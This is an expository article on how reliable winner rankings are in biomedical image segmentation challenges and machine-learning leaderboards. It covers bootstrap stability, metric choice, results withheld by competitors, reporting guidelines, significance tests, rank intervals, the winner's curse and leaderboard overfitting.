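### Recalculating the 2015 rankings

Published papers rarely give each entry's score on each scan, so Maier-Hein and colleagues had to ask the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges held in 2015 for these scores. They received data from 13 challenges, covering 124 tasks. They kept 56 tasks after excluding 42 with fewer than three entries, 25 with only one test case, and one where there was an explicit argument against using the Hausdorff distance.

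Their default was the most common scheme, a metric-based ranking by mean on a single metric. They then varied it and compared the results.

The default ranking scheme is often simpler than the one the organisers used, which might combine several metrics. Every 2015 challenge used the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, but not all of them used the Hausdorff distance. The recalculation therefore ranked some teams on a distance they had never been asked to keep small. It is best read as a test of common ranking methods, and a changed winner does not mean that a particular prize went to the wrong team.

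#### Changing the metric or the average

The largest change came from switching between two versions of the Hausdorff distance. In one task, the entry ranked last of ten on the ordinary version ranked first on HD95, which ignores the most distant 5% of points.

Taking the median instead of the mean also changed the order, as did ranking the entries on each case before averaging. In some tasks, almost every team moved. The order could change in important ways even when Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, stayed fairly high. Maier-Hein and colleagues give examples with a tau of 0.74 and 0.85. Suppose ten teams compete and the winner drops to fourth while the others keep their order. Only three of the 45 pairs of teams have swapped, so tau is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87.

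When the researchers resampled the test cases, rankings by mean were more stable than rankings by median, and metric-based rankings were more stable than case-based ones. Stability can't be the only reason to prefer a scheme, though, because a ranking that ignores performance, such as alphabetical order, would be perfectly stable.

#### Changing the annotator

Specialists don't all draw the same outline around a tumour, so the choice of annotator can also affect who wins. Only four tasks had separate outlines from more than one annotator. Three had two annotators and one had five, which gives 13 pairs of annotators to compare.

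Using the other annotator's outlines changed the ranking in 15% of the pairs with Dice, 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with HD95. Tau was never below 0.78 with Dice, but it fell as low as −0.02 with the Hausdorff distance, which means the two rankings in that case were almost uncorrelated.

Ten of the 13 pairs come from the one task with five annotators, so these percentages show that the choice of annotator can matter a great deal, but they are a poor estimate of how often it does.

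#### Changing the test cases

To see how much each ranking depended on the particular scans, the team drew 1,000 bootstrap samples for each task and re-ranked the entries on each sample. The winner's place was stable in 21% of the 56 tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95.

These are the study's best-known numbers. "Stable" appears to mean that the winner came first in all 1,000 samples. If so, a winner that came first in 990 of them would count as unstable, and the 21% figure is not a winner's chance of staying first.

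When teams were ranked by Dice, 15% of the losing teams in the median task came first in at least 1% of the samples. The 56 tasks had 419 losing entries, an average of seven to eight each, so in a typical task about one losing team might have won with a different draw of scans. In some tasks, every losing team came first in at least 1% of the samples.

Leaving a single scan out of the test set changed which entry came first in up to 16% of instances. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams took first place when one scan or another was left out.

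The 56 tasks come from at most 13 challenges, and tasks in the same challenge may share scans, annotators and competitors, so they are weaker evidence than 56 unrelated contests would be. Other researchers can't easily recheck the results because Maier-Hein and colleagues withheld the scores for individual scans to protect the competitors' privacy.

### Winning by leaving out bad results

Because 82% of all tasks had no information on missing results, Maier-Hein and colleagues estimated how much a team could have gained by withholding its worst results if the organisers ignored the missing ones.

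For each losing entry, the researchers deleted every result with a Dice score below 0.5, averaged the rest, and ranked that average against the other teams' complete results. This would have moved 25% of the 419 losing entries into first place. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way.

The researchers chose which results to delete by using the true scores, which a competitor would not have. They argue that anyone looking at the outlines would spot failures this bad. That seems fair for a liver, but failures might be harder to spot for a small lesion that even specialists disagree about. They also changed one entry at a time, so 25% is the share of losing teams that could have gained if no other team had deleted results.

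A companion study, *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* (Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), examined this more closely using 50 tasks from 2015 at MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference that hosted half of the tasks in the larger review. The two studies share most of their leading authors and use segmentation challenges from the same year, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

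This time there were 396 losing entries, and again 25% of them could have come first. The cut-off of 0.5 removed a median of 25% of the test cases, which organisers would surely notice. But deleting only the worst 5% of results, or one scan in a test set of 20, would still have put 11% of the losing entries first.

Of the 445 entries, 17% lacked results for some test cases. These entries were missing results for 16% of cases on average, and one was missing 73%. Reinke and colleagues don't accuse anyone of cheating. But a program that crashes on difficult scans gets the same undeserved boost as a team that leaves out its poor results, so organisers need a rule for missing results even if every competitor is honest. Only a third of MICCAI tasks stated that they penalised missing results.

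Organisers have increasingly asked teams to submit programs instead of files of results. Reinke and colleagues found in their 2025 review that 75% of biomedical imaging tasks did so by 2023. Teams then have less opportunity to hand-pick their results, although their programs could still fail to produce an outline for some scans.

### How organisers could have picked the winner

The companion study also considered whether organisers could abuse their position. About 40% of the organisers the team consulted had not published their complete ranking scheme before the contest. They may have had a good reason, such as stopping teams from tuning their programs to the scoring rule. But withholding the scheme also meant an organiser could, in principle, look at the results and then choose a scheme under which a rival lost.

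Reinke and colleagues ranked the entries in 45 tasks under 12 schemes, each combining one of three metrics (Dice, the Hausdorff distance or HD95) with metric-based or case-based ranking and with the mean or the median. In 93% of the tasks, at least one scheme produced a different winner from the default.

They show all 12 rankings for one task with 13 entries. These are the places of two of them, which the study calls A1 and A6:

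| Metric | Entry | Mean score | Median score | Mean of case ranks | Median of case ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | A1 | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Dice | A6 | 6th | 6th | 3rd | 4th |
| Hausdorff | A1 | 11th | 10th | 10th | 11th |
| Hausdorff | A6 | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| HD95 | A1 | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| HD95 | A6 | 1st | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A1 wins every Dice ranking but does badly in every ranking on the ordinary Hausdorff distance. It ranks higher under HD95, which discards the most distant points. This would be expected of a program that outlines the structure very well but leaves a few stray specks elsewhere in the image. A6 is probably tidier but overlaps a little less with the reference outline. An organiser could make either the winner by choosing the ranking method, but A13 came last in all 12 rankings.

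The metric also appears to have been the most important choice in the other tasks. Changing only the way of averaging, while keeping Dice, left the default winner in first place in 67% of the experiments. Across all the alternative schemes, including those with other metrics, the default winner came first only 28% of the time. These figures imply that the default winner came first in at most about one in seven of the rankings based on distance. A team picked at random would have come first almost as often, since an average task had about nine entries.

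### What larger test sets can and cannot fix

The problems shown by the resampling results and the A1 example need different remedies. When two programs are about equally good, either may rank first on a small test set, and more scans will help to separate them. But if one program has better overlap and the other has fewer stray marks, more scans will only confirm that the metrics rank them differently. The organisers then have to decide which kind of error matters more for the intended use.

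The evidence from 2015 comes from a period of small test sets, and the median has since grown from 20 cases to 102. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this should help. Let d be the winner's average lead over the runner-up, s the standard deviation of that lead from scan to scan, and n the number of scans. The runner-up overtakes the winner in a bootstrap sample with a probability of about

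Φ(−d√n / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average lead is a third of its standard deviation, the runner-up comes out ahead in about 7% of samples with 20 scans, but in fewer than one in 1,000 with 102. If the lead is only a tenth of its standard deviation, the runner-up still comes out ahead in about 16% of samples with 102 scans, and it takes around 1,000 scans to bring that below one in 1,000.

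Close contests may have become more common as teams converge on the same tools. If nearly all entries are versions of nnU-Net, the self-configuring segmentation program, the differences between them could be small enough to cancel out much of the benefit of a larger test set.

Later challenges give mixed results. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* reports that the winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn from 137 test cases, and that the top seven places were the same under every ranking scheme the organisers tried. Ranking by mean score was less robust than the other schemes, because a few missing outlines produced extreme distances. In the 2015 results, rankings by mean were the more stable.

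Rankings can also be stable because one entry is much better than the rest. In the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, nnU-Net came first in nearly every task and bootstrap sample, according to Antonelli and colleagues. In the three tasks that teams had not seen in advance, the median tau between the official ranking and the resampled ones was between 0.92 and 0.99. The stability of one task's ranking is a poor guide to another's, even within the same challenge. *DRAC 2022*, on a challenge about diabetic eye disease, reports a tau of 0.93 for outlining lesions, 0.88 for grading the disease and only 0.77 for judging image quality.

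Organisers chose to publish all of these checks, and those with unstable rankings may be less willing to do so. A fair comparison would require the scores from every segmentation challenge in a recent year, like those Maier-Hein and colleagues collected for 2015.

A challenge on finding tumours in whole-body scans shows that different metrics can rank teams differently even when the test set is large. *AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* (Dexl, Gatidis and colleagues, 2026) reports how programs from 17 teams performed on 200 scans. The organisers scored each program on the volume of healthy tissue it wrongly marked as tumour, the volume of tumour it missed, and its Dice score. Team Blackbean had the best Dice score, at 0.520, but wrongly marked an average of 161 millilitres of healthy tissue per scan and came second. The winner, BAMF Health,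 had a Dice score of 0.504 and wrongly marked 88 millilitres. No team came first under every ranking scheme.

The 200 scans also provided less evidence than they seem to. Fifty of them used a different radioactive tracer from the training data, and on these the median team wrongly marked 630 millilitres per scan, compared with 22 on the next-worst group. Averaged over the whole test set, those 50 scans accounted for about 158 of the median team's 165 millilitres per scan, so they largely decided the ranking on that metric.

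Organisers can deal with disagreement between metrics by choosing ones that measure different properties and saying in advance how much each will count. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* warns against using both Dice and intersection over union, two common measures of overlap so closely related that using both adds no information. An analysis of 138 biomedical challenges found that three had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings, in effect counting it twice.

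### A checklist for organisers

Maier-Hein and colleagues also surveyed 295 people from 23 countries. Of these, 92% thought the design of biomedical challenges should improve, and 71% wanted more quality control. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and colleagues, so the survey may have attracted people with complaints.

The study's main recommendation was that organisers publish the complete design before a challenge starts, using the list of 53 items. MICCAI tried this in 2018 with a shortened list of 40. Organisers had to fill in at least 90% of the items to submit a proposal, and the median for the 16 challenges was 100%. For earlier tasks, organisers had reported a median of 53% of the same items.

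The comparison is biased towards the new system because nobody could submit a proposal that was less than 90% complete, whereas the earlier figure came from whatever organisers had chosen to publish. Still, the trial showed that organisers could supply the information when a conference required it, which suggests that many of the earlier gaps were avoidable.

The list then became the basis of a formal guideline, *BIAS*, with 42 main items and 79 sub-items. It follows the model of CONSORT, the checklist that leading medical journals require for reports of randomised trials. Challenge organisers note the page of their paper on which each item appears, so that a reviewer can quickly see what is missing. They should also report how they tested the robustness of the ranking. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021)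 provides free software for these tests.

Some items address known problems. *BIAS* warns that people who annotate the test data should not also annotate extra training data for only some of the teams, because a program trained on that data could learn the annotator's habits and score better for matching them. According to *BIAS*, this has happened in at least one challenge, intentionally or not.

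From 2020, MICCAI also required organisers of accepted challenges to post their full designs online before the challenges began, much as researchers register a clinical trial. Organisers could change a design later, but they had to justify the change, and the earlier version remained visible. This makes it much harder to choose a ranking scheme after seeing who would win. By June 2020, organisers had changed the designs of 8 of that year's 28 challenges, mostly to move dates because of the pandemic.

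#### Whether reporting has improved

Reporting seems to have improved for the imaging device and ethics approval, but hardly at all for the instructions given to annotators. Organisers named the device for 25% of the tasks up to 2016 and reported on ethics approval for 32%. In Reinke and colleagues' review of 2018 to 2023, they gave information on the device for 57% of tasks, and on ethics approval for 65% of those where it applied. They described annotator instructions for 34% of the earlier tasks and fully documented them for 40% of the later ones. The two reviews worded and scored their items differently, so small changes mean little.

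*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) covers all the competitions officially registered with MICCAI over two years. The guideline explicitly asks for the labelling instructions or a link to them, but 76% of the competitions reported none. A nearly complete form can evidently still lack information needed to interpret the reference outlines.

Conferences also struggle to ensure that organisers do what they proposed. Maier-Hein and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that there was no way to check this. Reinke and colleagues found that only 40% of the later peer-reviewed challenges released their data under the licence that the conference chairs had approved. They are now revising *BIAS* through several rounds of expert consultation, adding items on data access, licences and how well the patients represent the population.

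The existing guideline lets organisers publish only each entry's average scores instead of its score on every test case. Outsiders need the individual scores to repeat the bootstrap, try the median or check whether one scan decided the winner.

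## Whether the winner is better by more than chance

Judging whether the winner is the best entry requires comparing its lead with how much the scores vary by chance. Statisticians have standard tools for this, but challenge organisers have rarely used them. Wiesenfarth and colleagues looked at 83 biomedical challenges with results published in journals and found no plots of ranking uncertainty for any of them.

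### How much luck a score contains

A test set is a sample of the cases a program might meet, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For accuracy, the share of cases an entry gets right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the entry's true accuracy and n is the number of test cases. An entry with a true accuracy of 80%, tested on 1,000 cases, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. On 95% of such test sets, its score falls within about 2.5 points of 80%. Organisers who want to halve the standard error need four times as many cases.

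Suppose entry A gets 820 of 1,000 cases right and entry B gets 800. If they had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 cases, A's two-point lead would be weak evidence that it is better, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.75 points. But a competition tests both entries on the same cases, so their results can be compared case by case. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, explains that such paired tests are generally more powerful because they remove the variation in case difficulty.

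For right-or-wrong results, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores the cases on which the two entries agree. Let a be the number of cases that only A gets right and b the number that only B gets right. If the entries are equally good, the statistic

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The scores of 82% and 80% could come from either of these patterns:

| Pattern | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Statistic | p-value |
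|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B mostly fail on the same cases | 780 | 40 | 20 | 160 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| A and B often fail on different cases | 710 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the entries are equally good. Chance is an adequate explanation for the second pattern but not for the first. Readers can't distinguish the two patterns from a leaderboard that shows only the two scores, which is another reason for organisers to publish results for every test case.

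For a score such as Dice, which measures the overlap between two outlines, a paired t-test can check whether one entry's lead over another is more than chance. It takes the difference between the two entries' scores on each scan and computes t = m/(s/√n), where m is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of scans. A small lead can be convincing if it is about the same on every scan.

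### Testing many entries at once

If 20 entries are equally good and someone tests all 190 pairs at the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten pairs on average will look significantly different by chance. Testing only the winner against the other 19 doesn't avoid the problem, because the tester picked the winner after seeing all 20 scores.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false positives and detects more real differences. It compares the smallest of K p-values with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017, so only the smallest passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass.

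The free toolkit from Wiesenfarth and colleagues, challengeR, combines such tests with the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases many times. They demonstrate it on two simulated challenges, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases. In the first, the algorithms' scores lie in separate bands, from 0.9 to 1.0 for the best down to 0.5 to 0.6 for the worst. In the second, all 250 scores come from the same distribution, so no algorithm is better than any other. Ranking by mean still orders the algorithms from first to fifth, and the order happens to be the same as in the first challenge, so a reader couldn't tell the two results apart from the ranks alone.

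In the toolkit's results, every redraw gives the same ranking when the algorithms really differ, but the rankings vary widely between redraws when the algorithms are equal. The toolkit also runs a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair, a paired test that uses the ranks of the differences, and applies Holm's correction. It finds no significant difference between any two of the equal algorithms, so the right result is a five-way tie for first place. It can also rank entries by how many rivals they significantly beat, giving tied entries the better rank.

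Wiesenfarth and colleagues applied challengeR to the results of 19 algorithms from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. In a task with many test cases, the winner came first in all 1,000 redraws. Another task had only ten test cases, and most algorithms scored almost perfectly on them. In at least 13 redraws of that task, statistical tests found no difference between any of the algorithms, so all 19 tied for first.

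A test that finds no difference doesn't show that two entries are equal. With ten scans, it could easily miss a difference that would matter to a hospital.

### A range for the score and a range for the rank

A confidence interval for a score gives a range of plausible values for one entry's true accuracy. In the example, the 95% interval is about 79.6% to 84.4% for A and about 77.5% to 82.5% for B. These intervals overlap a good deal, but the difference was significant in the paired test when the two entries mostly failed on the same cases. Readers who compare the error bars on a leaderboard may therefore mistake a significant difference for a tie.

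A confidence interval for a rank gives the places an entry could plausibly hold, and it depends on the other entries as well as the entry's own score. If 30 entries have true accuracies within a tenth of a point of each other, almost any of them could be first or last, even if each score is known quite precisely.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build rank intervals from paired t-tests with Holm's correction. With M entries, and first place as the best, their rule comes to this:

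best plausible rank = 1 + number of entries significantly better

worst plausible rank = M − number of entries significantly worse

If two of ten entries are significantly better than a given entry and five are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from third to fifth place.

Neuhof and Benjamini compared this rule with bootstrap intervals on simulated leaderboards, where they knew the true ranks. The bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no entries were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from the paired tests contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases.

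When two entries are equally good, one will still lead by luck on a large test set, and the bootstrap treats that lead as real because every redraw comes from the same test set. A short calculation shows that the lucky entry will keep first place in about 75% of redraws in a typical contest, and in at least 95% in one contest out of ten. This is another reason why the share of redraws in which a winner stays first should not be read as the probability that it is the best entry.

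Many leaderboards average results over several tasks, which can hide how much the ranks vary. Neuhof and Benjamini computed separate rank intervals for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The 15 models fell into distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but their intervals overlapped almost completely in abstract algebra, so the test couldn't rank them in that subject.

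They also combine the intervals from many tasks to predict a model's rank on a new one. With the settings in their examples, the predicted interval is guaranteed to contain the true rank at least 45% of the time. Someone choosing a model for a new task would probably want a stronger guarantee, which would require wider intervals.

### The winner's curse

Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 teams enter models that each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the organisers test them on 1,000 cases. Each score has a standard error of 1.26 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 2.4 points, above the true value. The winner therefore scores about 82.4% and the last team about 77.6%, a spread of nearly five points between equally good entries. The organisers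 should expect the winner to score 80% on 1,000 new cases.

This is the winner's curse, and it happens even if each team submits only once, with no earlier feedback from the test set. The effect grows slowly with the number of teams. The best score would average 80.7% with two teams, about 83% with 100 and about 84% with 1,000.

The errors in a real competition are not independent, because all the teams face the same cases. If the test set happens to include many blurred scans, every score drops. One can think of each team's error as having a part that all teams share and a part of its own. The shared part moves the whole leaderboard up or down, so it can't help one team overtake another. Only the individual part contributes to the winner's curse. If the errors of any two of the 20 teams have correlation ρ, the winner's average excess is

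excess = 1.87 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

The best score averages about 81.7% instead of 82.4% with a correlation of 0.5, and about 80.7% with a correlation of 0.9. If all the teams fail on the same cases, they all get the same score and the excess disappears.

Real differences in quality also reduce it, since an entry that is much better than the rest will win on almost any test set. If nothing else is known about the entries, the top scorer is still the best single guess at the top performer, though its true performance is probably lower than its score.

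Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's test cases and compared the top model's score on that subset with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess estimates how much luck raises the top score on a subset. They then scaled this estimate down, because luck affects scores less on a full benchmark. They used subsets because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when entries are nearly tied, as with the rank intervals.

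Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with 173 entries as of February 2026. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points and adjust both scores to 78.3%. Luck would add about 3 points if the 13 leading entries were equally good and made independent errors. The estimate is much lower, apparently because the entries attempted the same problems and differed in quality.

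Inflation of 0.9 points is still large compared with the usual margins. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. The largest adjustment was on an instruction-following benchmark with 50 cases, and the smallest was on a benchmark with 988. When Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other, the average error was 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it.

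In simulations where each model's true score was known, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error on a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. A corrected score can therefore still be off by a point or two in any one competition.

### The argument that medical competitions don't produce useful models

Oakden-Rayner, in *AI competitions don’t produce useful models*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion in 2019. Oakden-Rayner is a radiologist, and wrote the post when a new competition on detecting bleeding in brain scans had just opened. The argument goes roughly as follows:

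1. A useful model is one that does its task on patients it has never seen. A network design that other people reuse may be valuable, but it isn't what "useful model" means here.
2. A test set differs from the whole population of patients by chance. If it happens to contain mostly bleeds outside the brain tissue, it favours a program that is good at finding those.
3. When 100 teams test one model each, the best result is as likely to be a fluke as when one team tests 100 models. If 100 people each toss a fair coin ten times, about five of them will get eight or more heads, and it is over 99% certain that at least one will.
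4. A better model has better odds but still needs luck. A bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting eight or more.
5. The leading entries in medical competitions differ by less than the test sets can detect.
6. The winner is therefore not reliably the best model. Nor does its method show which techniques work, because nobody can tell a good method from one that happened to suit the test set.

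On this view, competitions are good for publicity, building a community and finding talent, and poor at developing models that doctors could use.

Oakden-Rayner supports the claim about small differences with calculations for three competitions, each with a Bonferroni correction for the number of entries:

| Competition | Test cases | Entries assumed | Highest-placed entry significantly worse than the winner |
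|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs (SIIM-ACR) | 3,200 | 500 | 192nd |
| X-rays (MURA) | 207 | 100 | 56th |
| Pneumonia (RSNA) | 3,000 | 350 | 30th |

The top two entries in the collapsed-lung competition differed by 0.0014 in Dice score. Oakden-Rayner calculated that telling them apart would take 920,000 cases, or 2.6 million after the correction.

These figures are too pessimistic. Oakden-Rayner added a disclaimer that the statistics were wrong and only meant to illustrate the idea, and that better methods would need data that public leaderboards don't show. The figure of 920,000 is about what the standard formula gives for two separate groups of patients with yes-or-no results and success rates near 87%. But the programs ran on the same scans, and Dice is not a yes-or-no score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a mean difference d, a paired t-test needs about

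n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

scans, where s is the standard deviation of the difference from scan to scan. If s were 0.05, about 10,000 scans would do. That is roughly a hundredth of Oakden-Rayner's figure and still three times the size of the test set, so the top two remain too close to separate. The claim that the winner was significantly better only than the 192nd entry and those below it is much more doubtful, since a paired test would probably have found differences higher up.

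Even if all six premises are true, the winning model may still be useful. The premises show only that nobody can tell which of the leading entries is the best. If 20 programs all find 95% of brain bleeds, it makes very little difference which one a hospital picks. Oakden-Rayner considers the objection that there may be a group of good models at the top, and replies that even the 150th entry was not significantly worse than the first. But that could mean that the top 150 are all good, or that the test was too weak to find the bad ones.

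Whether a model works depends on its own accuracy, which is easier to measure than a tiny difference between two models. With 3,000 test cases, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. This estimate applies only to patients like those in the test set, and a new hospital's patients may be quite different.

Large test sets can also distinguish better entries from worse ones when the differences are big enough. Oakden-Rayner agrees that results become more reliable as the test set grows. In the Decathlon, nnU-Net came first in nearly every bootstrap sample, which would be very unlikely if it had been one of many equally good entries.

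The point about techniques is stronger for a single competition than for a long series, because one win is little evidence of why a method won. But nnU-Net went on to win 33 of 53 further tasks, which luck on one test set can't explain. Oakden-Rayner accepts in a disclaimer that competitions can produce broadly useful architectures.

Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle take almost the opposite position, calling competitions the gold standard for empirical rigour in evaluating generative AI. The two views can be reconciled, because a competition may well test a model more fairly than its developers would and still be unable to show that the winner is better than the runner-up.

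### Small leads in published papers

Researchers who don't enter competitions make similar comparisons in their papers, often on datasets from past competitions. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the medical imaging conference, of which 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmenting them. In more than 80% of the papers, researchers claimed that their new method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

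The median lead was 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. On 500 images, a lead of 0.01 in accuracy means five more images classified correctly.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's top method was not really better than the second, given the reported scores. The estimate depends on how often the two methods succeed and fail on the same cases. The papers rarely report this, so the researchers used typical values from other data, including the Decathlon.

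The probability that a paper's claim was wrong was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% for 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The 86% figure includes claims with a 6% chance of being wrong as well as claims with a 40% chance, so it doesn't mean that 86% of the classification claims are false.

Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets because an outline contains much more information than a single right or wrong answer. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that classification papers would need at least eight times their median number of test images, or about 4,000, to support a lead of 0.01. Segmentation papers would need ten times their own median, or about 620.

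Suppose a new classifier and an old one disagree on 45 of 500 images, and the new one is right on 25 of these and the old one on 20. If we had no reason beforehand to favour either, there is about a 23% chance that the new one is no better. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the new one would be right on 200 of the disagreements and the old one on 160, and the chance would fall to about 2%.

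The study's main weakness is that Christodoulou and colleagues had to take their values for the agreement between methods from other datasets. The results changed little when they tried lower and higher values. Several of them had also worked on the earlier studies of challenge rankings, so the study comes from much the same group.

### Leads that depend on a few tasks

A lead can be too large to be luck and still come from a handful of tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, tested for this on ten public benchmarks covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. Oh took the top 20 models on each (14 on the two time-series benchmarks) and compared every pair. A pair counted as fragile if the model with the better average failed any of these tests:

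- The effect size, which is the mean lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, must exceed 0.2.
- The win rate, or the share of tasks on which the model does better, must exceed 60%.
- The breakdown point, the smallest share of tasks one would have to remove to cancel or reverse the lead, must exceed 20%.

In the earlier example with five scans, entry A fails all three tests if each scan stands for a task. A scored 0.80 on all five, while B scored 0.85 on four and 0.50 on the last. A has the better mean, 0.80 to 0.78, but its effect size is only 0.13 and its win rate is 20%. Removing the last scan, one of the five, puts B ahead, so the breakdown point is exactly 20%.

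The share of fragile pairs ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series benchmark scored by squared error, which gives a lot of weight to a few very bad forecasts. The relative gap between first and second place ranged from 0.08% to 1.9%.

When Oh varied the number of MMLU subjects from seven to all 57, the share of fragile pairs hardly changed. More tasks make it easier to measure a model's average lead, but a model that is strong in some subjects and weak in others remains so however many subjects the benchmark has.

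A pair can be fragile even when chance is unlikely to explain the difference. On MMLU, a Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in 75% of pairs, and 39% were fragile. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of pairs were both. In those pairs, the difference in averages was probably real but didn't reflect a large, consistent and robust lead.

Each of Oh's thresholds is fairly lenient, but a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of them, which raises the fragility rates. Someone who needs good average performance may also not care whether a model wins on most tasks. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, and objects only to calling a model "state of the art" based on averages alone.

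### Errors and luck in the reference answers

When the best entries make very few mistakes, errors in the reference answers can decide the ranking. Philippov, Salman and colleagues found this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on a benchmark where a program must pick the intended meaning of a word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river. Three lexicographers reviewed the suspicious items, and the team changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. Collecting more cases doesn't help if the new answers contain the same kinds of error.

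In forecasting contests, a good forecast can score badly by chance. A forecaster who gives an event a 6% chance may be almost exactly right and still get a terrible score if it happens. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other participants. The outcomes still determine who those participants are. In a contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, these scores predicted performance on held-out questions better than the usual scores did. The result was similar for 304 forecasters in a US intelligence programme. However, a forecaster who knows something the other top forecasters don't could lose points for disagreeing with them.

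### Who wins when the leaders are tied

Competition rules often state that chance plays no role, partly because many countries regulate gambling. Pavão points out that this isn't always true, since a team may win a cash prize with a score that is not significantly different from its rivals'. The winner of the collapsed-lung competition received $30,000, while the team 0.0014 behind received nothing.

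Organisers could instead report a tied group at the top. How many entries it contains depends on how they define it, as some of the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified show. Xu and colleagues give each one an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks when they redraw the problems:

| Entry | Score | Rank by score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 1–2 | 1–6 |
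| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 1–2 | 1–6 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 3 | 1–7 |
| live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 4 | 2–13 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 5–7 | 3–15 |

Two entries win by score. TRAE also wins if we count every entry in the table whose interval includes first place. It came first in 26% of the redraws, compared with 31% and 29% for the two leaders.

Xu and colleagues use a broader definition. They work down the leaderboard, adding entries to the top tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. This gives a tier of 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place. Rovo Dev is in the tier even though its interval doesn't include first or second place. The order within the tier is uncertain, but some of its members are unlikely to be the best. The tier also grows with wider intervals, to 24 entries if they contain 95% of the ranks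 and 29 if they contain 99%.

The model confidence set that Williams describes is better suited to awarding a prize. It starts with all the entries and tests whether they could be equally good. If the test rejects this, it removes an entry and tests the rest again, until it can no longer reject equality. The entries that remain include the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Organisers would have to fix that level before the contest, since otherwise they could choose it to include or exclude a particular team. With a small test set, half the entries might remain, and organisers would have to tell a sponsor that all of them had won.

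When the leading models are statistically tied, people can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost. On the word-meaning benchmark, the best model scored 95.6% and led by a fraction of a point, but Philippov and colleagues found no significant difference between the top three model families. Costs varied more than 1,200-fold among the high-accuracy models.

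## Whether repeated submissions overfit the leaderboard

The winner's curse inflates the top score even if every team submits only once. Most competitions let teams submit many times and see a score each time, so a team can build on its lucky results until its entry fits the particular test cases behind the public leaderboard. This adaptive overfitting can be severe in theory, but researchers who looked for it in real competitions found little.

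### How feedback turns noise into a higher score

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 test cases, and a team tries a worthless change to its program. The change alters the answers on 20 borderline cases, and it is as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. The team submits the new version and keeps the change only if the score goes up.

The team gains about 1.8 cases per attempt on average on the public leaderboard by keeping only the lucky changes. After 20 attempts it has gained about 35 cases, or 0.9 percentage points, although the program is no better. The same changes gain nothing on average on the private leaderboard, because the team never learned how they scored there.

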